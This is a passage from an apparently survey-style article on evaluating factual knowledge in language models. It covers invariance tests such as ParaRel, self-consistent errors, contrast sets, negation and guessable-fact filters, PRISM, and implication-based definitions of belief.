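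Scores that combine agreement with correctness avoid rewarding a model for repeating a mistake. *UniArk* (2024) adds a version of pairwise consistency restricted to correct predictions. To compare languages, *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measures the share it also judges correctly in the other language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) compares agreement separately for pairs with two, one or no correct answers, which shows whether a new method makes a model more consistent or only more accurate.

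### ParaRel

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced ParaRel, the first large invariance test of factual knowledge, in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. ParaRel contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation. The researchers started from LAMA's single pattern for each relation, added the valid paraphrases from Jiang and colleagues' collection, searched Wikipedia for others and wrote the rest themselves.

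They measured pairwise consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one correct answer, and restricted each model to the possible answers for each relation. This made the task easier than LAMA.

| Model | Correct with LAMA's pattern | Pairwise consistency | Correct with every pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |
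| Always the most common answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |

The most consistent model, BERT-large, still gave different answers in about two out of five pairs. The procedure in the last row ignores the subject and is perfectly consistent.

BERT's wrong answers often stayed the same across wordings too. For facts it got wrong with every wording, BERT-large still gave the same answer in 48.1% of pairs of wordings, compared with 65.2% for facts it got right at least once. In one example, it named Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger under all three wordings, even though the product's name contains the right answer.

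Elazar and colleagues then trained the smaller BERT model to give matching predictions across patterns. On relations they had not used in this training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. When they left out the ordinary word-prediction training that ran alongside it, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%, so a model can become more consistent by losing what it knew.

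### Which changes still move the answers

Format changes matter much less than older studies suggested, at least when the grading is sound. Hua and colleagues had people grade answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. For 73% of the questions, the grade was the same under all 12 templates. GPT-4.1-mini kept the same grade on 88% of the SimpleQA questions, but most of those answers were probably wrong under every template, since the model gets only about 15% of SimpleQA right in tests by Faghih and colleagues. On a set of hard science questions, Gemma 2 kept the same grade on only 52%.

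Rewording the question itself has a larger effect on obscure facts. GPT-4.1 received at least two different grades across rewordings on 29.7% of SimpleQA questions, against 15.1% for a set of school mathematics problems. Across all 13 models that Faghih and colleagues tested, average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points. Grades varied less for larger models and for models with thinking switched on, but they still varied. Calderon and colleagues found no effect of phrasing on their own benchmark, WikiProfile.

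One possible reason wording matters is that models handle familiar text better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to encode sentences in a simple cipher. It succeeded with 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones. Odd phrasing may handicap a model in a similar way, although recalling a fact is a different task.

Irrelevant sentences also move answers. Wu and colleagues found that newer models were generally steadier on school statistics questions, but even the strongest they tested sometimes changed their answers. The identity of the person asking can matter as well. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) measured whether models gave the same facts to people from different demographic groups. Grok-4, Grok-3 and GPT-5 were the most consistent, but newer models were not reliably better, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored below the older Claude Haiku 3.5. (A user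 who objects to an answer can change it too, but that tests whether the model stands by what it said, which a later section covers.)

Even capable models can answer less accurately when a question is put in another language. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on the same questions in six languages. Larger models were more accurate, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still did noticeably better in some languages than in others. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that consistency depends partly on the language family and the script. Language also matters when a model only has to judge whether a statement is true. *SWORD* (2026) tested models on 20,000 true or distorted statements in eight languages and found that their ability to reject the false ones varied by language.

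Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* that when a model does worse on a question in another language, it can usually still reach the fact but is less sure of it. They translated questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 all did worse on the translations. One question, from a Hindi page, asks when the organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, which was in 1992. A model's Hebrew answers should scatter around 1992 if it can reach this fact but is less sure of it, and should have no particular relation to 1992 if it cannot reach the fact.

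To tell these apart, the researchers sampled ten answers in each language and combined them. Combining answers cancels random scatter, but it cannot correct a set of answers that centres on the wrong one. The gap between languages shrank steadily as they added samples, and they estimated that scatter explained 90 to 95% of cases. A tester who takes one answer per language will therefore overstate the gap. The result is good evidence against separate stores of facts for each language in these models. It does not show that the shared answer is right, because a mistake a model makes in both languages counts as agreement.

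Training can improve consistency between languages, but the best method for accuracy may not be the best for consistency. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Training on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training set. A different method gave the largest gains in consistency, but those gains did not carry over when the model had to write its own answers.

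The newest models in these studies date from 2025, and those released in late 2026 may be steadier.

### What a changed answer can mean

If a model's answer changes when a question is reworded, the rewording may have changed what the question means. Wu and colleagues warn that paraphrases written by language models can drift in meaning, and that even versions with nearly the same words can mean different things. "Which band supported Oasis?" and "Which band did Oasis support?" share most of their words but have different answers.

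Some prompts keep the material the same but change the task. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave small models the same pairs of sentences with instructions that stressed either support or contradiction between them. The models' judgements shifted measurably with the instructions. A model that responds to such emphasis is arguably following its instructions, so it would be odd to count this as a failure of invariance.

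There is no general rule for which changes should not matter. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) draws on Nozick's later book *Invariances* (2001), in which an objective fact is one that stays the same under all admissible transformations. Nozick thought that people could discover which transformations are admissible only gradually, as they learned more facts. Similarly, two wordings may seem equivalent to a tester until someone notices that the band's members had played together earlier under another name.

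Even when the versions are equivalent, a changed answer has more than one explanation. A model may answer the original question correctly but fail on a paraphrase. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) treats such a model as one that may have the fact but can't reliably produce it. The model may instead have guessed correctly the first time.

The same doubt applies when rewording corrects an error. Kim, Gal and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions and checked whether a model that got a question wrong answered any other version of it correctly. It did so for 62% of the errors, and the researchers concluded that in these cases the model had access to the knowledge. But for the median question in this group, Gemma answered only 17% of the 30 paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. A model choosing at random among six or seven plausible answers would do about as well. The 62%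 figure also depends on how many versions are tried, since adding versions can raise it but never lower it.

Faghih and colleagues had models write several paraphrases of a question before answering it, hoping to bring out facts that the original wording did not. GPT-3.5 then declined to answer much less often, but most of the additional answers were wrong. Its share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

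### When a wrong answer is stable

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. On the Kreeda Bharti question, Gemini 2.5 Flash always answered 1986 at temperature zero. At the default temperature, its answers varied by about eight years but averaged 1991.7, which is almost exactly right. A tester who looked only for stability would have preferred the less accurate answer given at temperature zero.

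In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors, which they defined as cases where the greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes.

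This is a serious problem for methods that detect errors by looking for disagreement between samples. One of the best known, semantic entropy, groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of samples in group $c$. The more the answers differ, the higher the entropy and the more suspicious the answer. If all the samples mean the same thing, there is one group with $p_c = 1$ and the entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. The method then can't rate a self-consistent error as more suspicious than any correct answer.

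The measurements bear this out. Tan and colleagues scored each detector by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, so that guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. Probes did better on self-consistent errors but still lost accuracy compared with the other kind. (Whether hidden states themselves stay stable under rewording is a separate question, which comes up later.)

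Varying the context can change some answers that stay the same under repeated sampling. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues found that stability when irrelevant sentences were added separated correct from incorrect answers with a score of 0.82 on the same scale, compared with 0.79 for repeated sampling and 0.77 for paraphrasing. The advantage is modest, and like the other methods, this one misses errors that a model repeats consistently. The researchers found a group of questions that models tended to get wrong in the same way whatever the context. They labelled these questions "biased" and suggested that common misconceptions might be responsible.

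Letting the model admit ignorance can reveal errors that rewording alone misses. In tests by Kim, Gal and colleagues, 36% of errors persisted across all versions without the model ever expressing doubt. That share fell to 4% when one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. Rewording did not correct most of these errors, but the model now expressed doubt under at least one version. Seven uncertainty-based detectors still missed, on average, half of the confident, persistent errors that remained.

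Another approach is to ask a second model. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a probe on a second model's hidden states as it read the first model's answer, which improved detection in all their tests. A second model can therefore help detect errors that the first model repeats in every sample, but it will still miss a falsehood that both models learned from the same sources. Lopez-Paz proposes that a model should answer from several perspectives and keep only what the answers share, but concedes that this cannot expose errors common to the model's whole training corpus. Exposing those requires other models, searches for outside evidence or experiments.

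A correct answer that stays the same under rewording may still be a guess. For example, a model may name the same venue, the Boardwalk, for every Manchester band. The tester has to ask about another band to expose this habit, because further rewordings and translations won't, and a second model with the same habit will give the same answer.

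## Checking that a different fact gets a different answer

A sensitivity test should change only one detail of the question, so that nothing else can account for a change in the answer. For Oasis, the pairs might look like this:

| What changes | Original question | Changed question | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | At which club did Oasis play their first concert? | At which club did the Smiths play their first concert? | The Boardwalk; the Ritz |
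| Relation | Who wrote the Oasis song "Wonderwall"? | Who sang the Oasis song "Wonderwall"? | Noel Gallagher; Liam Gallagher |
| Date | Who was the drummer in Oasis in 1994? | Who was the drummer in Oasis in 1996? | Tony McCarroll; Alan White |
| Negation | Which club hosted the first Oasis concert? | Which club did not host the first Oasis concert? | The Boardwalk; any other club |
| Premise | At which club did Oasis play their first concert? | At which club did Oasis play their first concert with Morrissey as their singer? | The Boardwalk; none, because Morrissey was never their singer |

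The model passes a pair only if it answers both questions correctly. Suppose a tester pairs the Oasis question with the same question about each of ten other bands, none of which started at the Boardwalk. A model that names the Boardwalk for every band gets 10 of its 20 answers right, all of them about Oasis, but passes none of the ten pairs. A model that picks at random between each pair's two correct clubs also gets about half of its answers right, but it passes about a quarter of the pairs.

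In general, if a model answers a share $p$ of the original questions and a share $q$ of the changed questions correctly, the share of pairs it passes, $r$, must lie within these limits:

$$\max(0,\; p+q-1) \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min(p,\, q)$$

If a model answers the first question correctly in 80% of pairs and the second correctly in 80%, it may answer both correctly in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs, depending on how often its errors fall in the same pair. Accuracy on single questions therefore doesn't determine the pair score, so a tester has to report both.

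### How close the alternatives should be

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extend the pair to a contrast set, which is a group of questions close to an original question $x$, usually with different correct answers. A model is consistent on the set $C(x)$ if its answer $\hat{y}$ is right every time:

$$\hat{y}(x') = y' \quad \text{for every } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

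The definition requires a measure of how far apart two questions are, but no formula can identify which changes of wording are small yet meaningful. Gardner and colleagues left the choice of changes to experts on each dataset. They advised against consulting a model's answers while writing the changes, because that would tailor the test to that model's weaknesses.

For factual questions, the alternatives should share whatever cues a guess could rest on, which is one way to choose among Goldman's relevant alternatives. Both correct answers should be of the same type. If the original question asks for a club and the changed one asks for a year, a model will change its answer just by recognising what kind of answer is wanted. "Who wrote 'Wonderwall'?" and "Who sang 'Wonderwall'?" are a harder pair because both answers are Gallagher brothers. Calderon and colleagues followed a similar rule in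 their multiple-choice questions, where the wrong options match the right one in type and theme.

The two answers should also be about equally famous. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that models lean towards popular options in multiple-choice questions. If one band started at a famous club and the other at an obscure one, the model may get the first right and the second wrong only because it leans towards famous clubs.

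A tester can pair subjects at several levels of similarity and report the results for each level separately. Suppose a model passes 95% of pairs of Oasis and a band from another country, but only 60% of pairs of Oasis and another Manchester band. The model can tell British bands from foreign ones, but some of its answers about Manchester bands probably depend on the city rather than the particular band.

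### What contrast sets found

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets, most of which supply a text for the model to read. Each change usually took one to three minutes. BERT correctly classified 93.8% of the original film reviews as positive or negative, but only 84.2% of the changed ones, and it got every review right in 77.8% of the sets. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, and it got every question right in 59.0% of the sets. People scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the changed ones, so the changed reviews were not simply harder.

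A program that analyses sentence structure gave the clearest example of a fixed habit. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". The program got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs like this, while choosing at random between the two readings would have given about 25%. Gardner and colleagues concluded that the program was biased towards one reading for each combination of words, whatever followed.

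Later models still repeat an answer after the question changes, though the rate varies widely. In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite questions so that they contradicted the originals, and left the accompanying documents unchanged. The models could reply "I don't know". On questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining several documents, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer 40% of the time, GPT-4o 18% and DeepSeek-V3 13%. On a second benchmark, GPT-4o did so only 2% of the time.

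Fang and colleagues attribute the repeated answers to memorised benchmark questions. The test does not distinguish memorisation from careless reading of the new question, which would also produce repeated answers.

### Adding "not"

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted a negation into the sentences of the LAMA benchmark and compared each model's predictions with and without it. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". In the largest group, of about 20,000 facts, BERT-large's first choice was the same for 45% of the pairs, compared with 89% for one version of ELMo, an older model.

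As a check, Kassner and Schütze also replaced the subject of the sentence, for example changing Einstein to Newton. For most groups of facts, this altered BERT's ranking of possible answers significantly more than adding "not" did. BERT's answers therefore depended on the subject but only a little on the negation.

They then trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It completed about 90% of the sentences from its training correctly but only about 20% of new ones. When they trained it further to label sentences as true or false, it labelled all the new ones correctly. This suggests that BERT could learn negation from true/false labels but did not learn it from predicting missing words.

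Kassner and Schütze's other probe, mispriming, is an invariance test. They put a misleading word before a sentence that BERT-large had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", for example, BERT-large answered "talk". In the largest group, BERT-large got about 60% of the completions wrong when the added word was a wrong answer it had already ranked highly, and about 22% wrong when the word was random. Newer models resist distraction better but not completely, as Wu and colleagues' tests with irrelevant sentences showed.

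Negation remains a problem for models released in 2026. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) built about 105,000 pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?". When a model answered the original question correctly, they checked whether it gave a different answer to the negated one. On questions from PopQA, a benchmark of facts about people, places and works, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 55% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 66% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models repeated the answer that the negated question had excluded.

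Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how four smaller models process negation. These models weaken support for the original answer and strengthen support for a default alternative of the same type, such as Paris for a question about capitals. When support for the original answer is very strong, the weakening is not enough to stop the model from repeating it.

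These results are weak evidence of whether a model knows the fact. Almost any city is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of India?", so a model that doesn't know the capital will probably pass that half of the pair. Failure is also ambiguous, because people rarely ask such questions and a model may treat "not" as a mistake. The checks on the questions covered grammar and meaning, but deliberately excluded whether anyone would naturally ask them. Negated pairs therefore test how a model reads questions better than they test what it knows, and a tester interested in facts should prefer to change the subject, the relation or the date.

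### Facts that a model can guess

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, describe a person at a quiz who gives the same two answers that BERT gave. The person correctly says that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French, but then answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The score is 50%, but the second answer makes it seem doubtful that the person knew the first.

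To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues removed guessable facts from LAMA with two filters. The first deleted a question if the subject's name contained the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". The second prompted BERT for the language, city or country in which each part of a person's name was common, and deleted the question if the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions. BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 24.6% after the first filter and to 23.0% after both.

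Poerner and colleagues found evidence that the score didn't fall simply because the remaining questions were harder. When they applied both filters, the smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2% if it was given the subjects' names. It fell only from 29.1% to 28.2% if each name was replaced with a list of numbers derived from Wikipedia, which kept the model from using the spelling. A drawback of the filters is that they delete a question about a French actor with a French name even if the model knows the actor's language.

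Newer models are probably better at this kind of guessing. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites evidence that language models predict nationality from names substantially better than earlier neural networks, and tries to improve their predictions further by having them recall famous people with the same name. *NameBERT* (2026) examined GPT-4o's answers to 1,041 SimpleQA questions that ask for a person's name. GPT-4o got 33.6% right, and the national origins of its wrong names largely matched those of the right ones. GPT-4o may have been guessing names that suited the question, but the comparison covers only the totals, so it cannot show this for any single answer.

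Contrast pairs can remove the cue a name gives without deleting questions. According to *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026), even people find it hard to tell Argentines from Uruguayans by name. If a pair consists of an Argentine and a Uruguayan footballer, their names are therefore little help in guessing nationality. When Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, they instead used a language model to identify guessable facts and excluded them.

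The wording of a question can also suggest an answer, whatever subject it asks about. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second set of questions from LAMA's 41 relations, with the same number of questions for each possible answer to a relation. If BERT-large were recalling facts, its answers should have become just as evenly spread.

| Average over relations | LAMA | Balanced set |
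| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
| Questions covered by BERT-large's five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| BERT-large's accuracy | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT-large kept giving the same few answers, and its accuracy fell by almost half. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject, leaving only "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the spread of answers still correlated strongly with the spread BERT gave when the prompts included the subjects. They called this "guided guessing", in which the wording supplies a set of likely answers and the subject has only a small effect on the choice. But BERT-large was not merely guessing from the wording, because always naming the most common answer would score 1.7% on the balanced set, and BERT-large was right about ten times as often.

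This casts doubt on the higher-scoring sentence patterns Jiang and colleagues collected for LAMA. When a model was tested on where people worked, the pattern "x used to work in y" gave 11.0% accuracy, while "x was born in y" gave 40.3%. The second pattern is about birthplace, but the answers it produces happen to resemble the correct answers in LAMA. The higher score therefore came largely from a better match with the answer key, not from facts the first pattern had missed.

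Testers can use the hidden-subject check on any model by asking a question without naming its subject, such as "At which Manchester club did the band play their first concert?" If the model often says "the Boardwalk", the same answer when the question names Oasis is weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

### PRISM

Saynova and colleagues combined several of these checks in PRISM, a method for collecting examples of a model recalling a fact, relying on a cue or guessing. They applied it to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, using seven relations with at least five wordings each. PRISM asks three questions about each completion:

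1. Is the model completing a fact at all, with an answer of the right type?
2. Is it confident? The answer must be among its top three for at least five wordings.
3. Could it rest on a cue? The filters look for an answer contained in the subject's name, an answer that the name suggests, and an answer that appears even when "he", "she" or "it" replaces the subject.

Memorisation cannot be observed from the answers, so Saynova and colleagues estimated it from how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. They treated subjects with few views as unlikely to have been memorised. To collect completions that could only rest on cues, they used the made-up people mentioned earlier, along with invented towns, bands and companies. The groups for GPT-2 XL were as follows:

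| Group | How the researchers chose it | Example | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences that do not continue with a name or number | Nara also enjoyed success in the *singles* | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Real but obscure subject; answer in the top three for only one wording | Sonar Kollektiv originated in *Russia* (in fact Berlin) | 3,282 |
| Cue | Made-up subject; confident answer; one kind of cue found | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of *Ukraine* | 8,352 |
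| Exact recall | Popular subject; confident and correct answer; no cue found | Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore* | 1,322 |

The made-up subjects work like the second half of a contrast pair, except that no answer is correct. GPT-2 XL placed Serok Nuvrome, who does not exist, in Ukraine under six wordings. A tester could also invent a Manchester band and ask where it first played. If the model answers "the Boardwalk", this is evidence that it habitually gives that answer for Manchester bands. A response that it doesn't recognise the band would not show that habit.

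Saynova and colleagues then used causal tracing, in which researchers disrupt a model's hidden states for the subject, restore them one place at a time and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. For exact recall, restoring the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a clear effect. For guesswork and ordinary text, restoring the late layers at the end of the prompt had the largest effect. For cues, no single place stood out.

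A second method blocks the flow of information from the subject to the end of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, this cut the probability of the answer by about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for ordinary text. A small classifier trained on the causal tracing results also sorted completions into the four groups with 72 to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

These differences support the idea that a model can reach the same answer in different ways. They also matter for earlier research on where models store facts. When Saynova and colleagues mixed equal numbers of examples of exact recall, cues and guesswork, the average result looked like exact recall, although two thirds of the examples involved cues or guesswork.

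However, exact recall involves popular subjects and the cue group involves made-up ones, so some of the internal differences between the groups may reflect how familiar the name is rather than how the model reached its answer. The results also depended on whether the researchers looked at high-probability or low-probability answers within a group. The filters also missed some cues, such as when GPT-2 XL confidently connected the made-up Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy and placed a made-up group called Oasis of Prejudice in London. PRISM is designed to collect clear examples and leaves many completions unclassified.

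### Questions whose answer depends on the date

The correct answer to "Where did Oasis play their most recent concert?" changed when the band reunited in 2025, so a model whose training ended before then could only name a concert from 2009. To test what it learned, the tester should either grade the answer against what was true when its training ended or put a date in the question.

If both questions include a date, the tester can change the year and nothing else. A model that names Alan White as the drummer for both 1994 and 1996 is either ignoring the date or knows only the later drummer. The tester should also include two years with the same answer, such as 1996 and 1998, when White was the drummer. Otherwise a model that gives a new name whenever the year changes will look better informed than it is.

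Models do worse on changeable facts even when the question has no date. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from 2023 on about 47,000 questions. The chat version of Llama 2 scored 56 out of 100 on fixed facts with one answer, 51 on fixed facts with several answers, such as a country's neighbours, and 32 on facts that change, such as a footballer's team. A model trained on text in no particular order encounters a footballer's successive teams much as it encounters a country's several neighbours. Having several possible answers therefore does not explain the whole drop, since the model still scored 51 on fixed facts with several answers.

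The researchers also trained probes to tell changeable facts from fixed ones. On relations not seen in training, the probes were mostly 85 to 89% accurate at separating changeable facts from fixed facts with one answer, compared with 64% for a classifier given only the sentence patterns. The models' hidden states therefore carry information about whether a fact is of a kind that changes, but this does not mean that the models know which answer was correct in a given year.

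### Questions with a false premise

If a tester asks at which club Oasis first played with Morrissey as their singer, the correct response is to reject the question. A model that answers "the Boardwalk" may know where Oasis first played and have overlooked the false premise, or it may believe that Morrissey was in the band. Asking separately whether Morrissey ever sang with Oasis can distinguish these explanations.

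*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested small open models on CREPE, a collection of questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. The models answered the false-premise questions as fluently as the sound ones. When the researchers asked directly whether the premise was sound, Qwen2.5-7B gave an average score of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for unsound ones. It scored false premises slightly lower but still usually accepted them.

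CREPE's questions with and without false premises come from the same source. On another benchmark, SelfAware, the researchers could separate answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, but found that most of this success was specific to the benchmark. If the two kinds of question differ in style or topic, a model can reject the right ones without checking any premise. Changing one detail and keeping the rest fixed prevents this.

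Every false-premise question also needs a matching question with a sound premise, because a model that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In one experiment in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, a threshold limited most of the models to answering 7 to 9% of the false-premise questions. The models then answered only 9 to 25% of the sound questions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) likewise reports that checking premises poorly makes models worse at ordinary questions.

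### When a failed pair misleads

Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A failure shows that a model has not mastered the task, but a pass does not show that it has, because no set covers every nearby question. A machine could pass every pair by looking up stored replies, as a later section discusses. When the text is supplied, as in most of their datasets, a failure is fairly informative because the model had everything it needed. With closed-book questions, a failure is also ambiguous, because the two answers depend on separate facts.

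Suppose that a model knows the first venue of 70% of bands and never guesses correctly. If its knowledge of one band is independent of its knowledge of another, it will pass 49% of pairs. In another 42%, it will know only one of the two venues, and in 9% it will know neither. Most failed pairs therefore contain a fact that the model knows. Larger contrast sets make this worse. With five bands, the model would get the whole set right only about 17% of the time.

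A wrong answer often shows what went wrong. If a model names the Boardwalk for both Oasis and the Smiths, its answer about Oasis is in doubt. If it answers that it does not know where the Smiths first played, that shows ignorance about the Smiths but no habit that would explain its answer about Oasis. If it names the Haçienda for the Smiths, it has probably guessed, and the tester should check whether it also guessed for Oasis. To test the Oasis fact alone, a tester can ask about several other bands and count how often the model wrongly answers "the Boardwalk", ignoring other mistakes.

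The model may also have the second fact but fail to produce it. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models store obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but are much worse at recalling them. A model can therefore fail the test when the partner band is obscure, even if it has both facts.

A model can know two facts and still answer a question comparing them incorrectly. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models to compare pairs of items by a numerical property, and also asked for the number for each item. The models' own numbers implied the right comparison substantially more often than their direct answers gave it. A tester who asked only for the comparison would have attributed errors caused by a shortcut to missing knowledge.

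## Checking what follows from the fact

Many authors also require a model to accept what a fact implies. Without this requirement, a model could pass by naming the Boardwalk, a Manchester club, as the venue of Oasis's first concert under every wording, and naming the right clubs for other bands, even if it also placed that concert in Liverpool. Most people would doubt that such a model knew where the band started.

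One argument for this comes from Crispin Sartwell's defence of the true-belief account. The account seems to count a lucky guess as knowledge, but Sartwell replies that a guess is not a belief, because a belief always belongs to a system of related beliefs. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a definition for language models. A model believes a statement p in the full sense if it meets three conditions:

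1. It gives p high confidence compared with the alternatives.
2. It believes every statement that follows logically from p.
3. It believes nothing that implies that p is false.

### All implications or only the relevant ones

Nobody meets the second condition. To meet it, anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them, including those that no one has proved. Even a model that accepted each implication with an independent probability of 0.99 would accept all of a set of 100 only 37% of the time. The condition is even stronger than the closure principle that Nozick denied, which covers only conclusions that a person has inferred.

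Fierro and colleagues base a weaker definition on the work of J. L. Austin. It covers only relevant implications, and the model need only believe them with high probability, for which they suggest a threshold of 0.95:

$$P(\text{the model believes } q \mid p \text{ implies } q) > 0.95$$

To show that a model meets this threshold, a tester who samples relevant implications at random needs about 59 correct answers in a row. A model that accepted only 95% of the relevant implications would answer 59 in a row correctly slightly less than 5% of the time.

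The tester must also decide which implications are relevant. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. But this does not follow logically, since a footballer can live in another city. Most interesting implications need a second fact, as these questions about Oasis show:

| Question | Correct answer | Second fact needed |
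| --- | --- | --- |
| In which city did Oasis play their first concert? | Manchester | The Boardwalk was in Manchester |
| Did Oasis play their first concert in a stadium? | No | The Boardwalk was a small club |
| Did Oasis and the Smiths play their first concerts at the same club? | No | The Smiths started at the Ritz |

A model may get the city wrong because it does not know where the Boardwalk was, so the tester should ask about each second fact separately. A correct answer can also mislead, because "Manchester" is an easy guess for a band from Manchester. The Clash are a better test because they were a London band that played their first gig in Sheffield.

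How the model fails also matters. If it doesn't know which city Oasis first played in, it has failed to draw a conclusion, as people often do. If it says "Liverpool" but places the Boardwalk in Manchester, its answers contradict each other, and it is unclear what it believes about the concert.

### The platypus test

Fierro and colleagues illustrate their definitions by asking whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, knows that platypuses are mammals. They instructed the model to be truthful and used greedy decoding. It answered that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur, as the fact implies. It also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. Together, these last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals:

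$$\forall x\,(\text{Mammal}(x) \rightarrow \neg\text{LaysEggs}(x)),\;\; \text{LaysEggs}(\text{platypus}) \;\vdash\; \neg\text{Mammal}(\text{platypus})$$

The model therefore fails the third condition, so by the strict definition it does not know that platypuses are mammals. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it does know this by the probabilistic definition, because almost no mammals lay eggs.

The contradiction arises only if "mammals do not lay eggs" means that no mammal does. In ordinary English, such sentences allow exceptions, so people can say that birds fly without denying that penguins are birds. Llama-3 seems to have used the sentence in this way. When the researchers asked it to explain step by step whether platypuses are mammals, it described monotremes, the group that includes platypuses, as mammals that lay eggs. Its short answer left out this exception, which suggests a loose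 generalisation about mammals rather than ignorance about platypuses. A tester could check this by asking whether any mammal lays eggs.

Even a real contradiction would show only that at least one of the three answers was false, not which one. Llama-3's answers that platypuses are mammals and that mammals do not lay eggs also imply that platypuses do not lay eggs. By the strict definition, then, one false generalisation about mammals would mean that the model knows neither that platypuses are mammals nor that they lay eggs.

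The argument for the probabilistic verdict is also weak. The definition concerns the share of a fact's implications that the model believes, but Fierro and colleagues appeal to how often a generalisation holds among mammals. They do say that the example is simple and that a proper test would sample many more statements.

### Changing a fact to see what else changes

When a model gets an implication right, it may have worked it out from the fact or learned it directly from its training data. Many texts that mention the first Oasis concert name both the club and the city. Knowledge editing, which changes a stored fact by altering the model, allows a more controlled experiment. Suppose researchers edit a model so that it names the Leadmill, a club in Sheffield, as the venue. The training data probably didn't include the claim that Oasis first played in Sheffield, so if the model now names Sheffield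 as the city, it has probably used the edited fact.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark for this purpose called RippleEdits. It covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects. For the random and popular groups, the researchers replaced the object of each fact with a false one of the same type, such as London as the capital of France. Each edit had an average of about 19 to 27 questions about facts within two steps of the subject or object. The researchers scored a model on a question only if the edit had succeeded and the model could answer the question before the edit.

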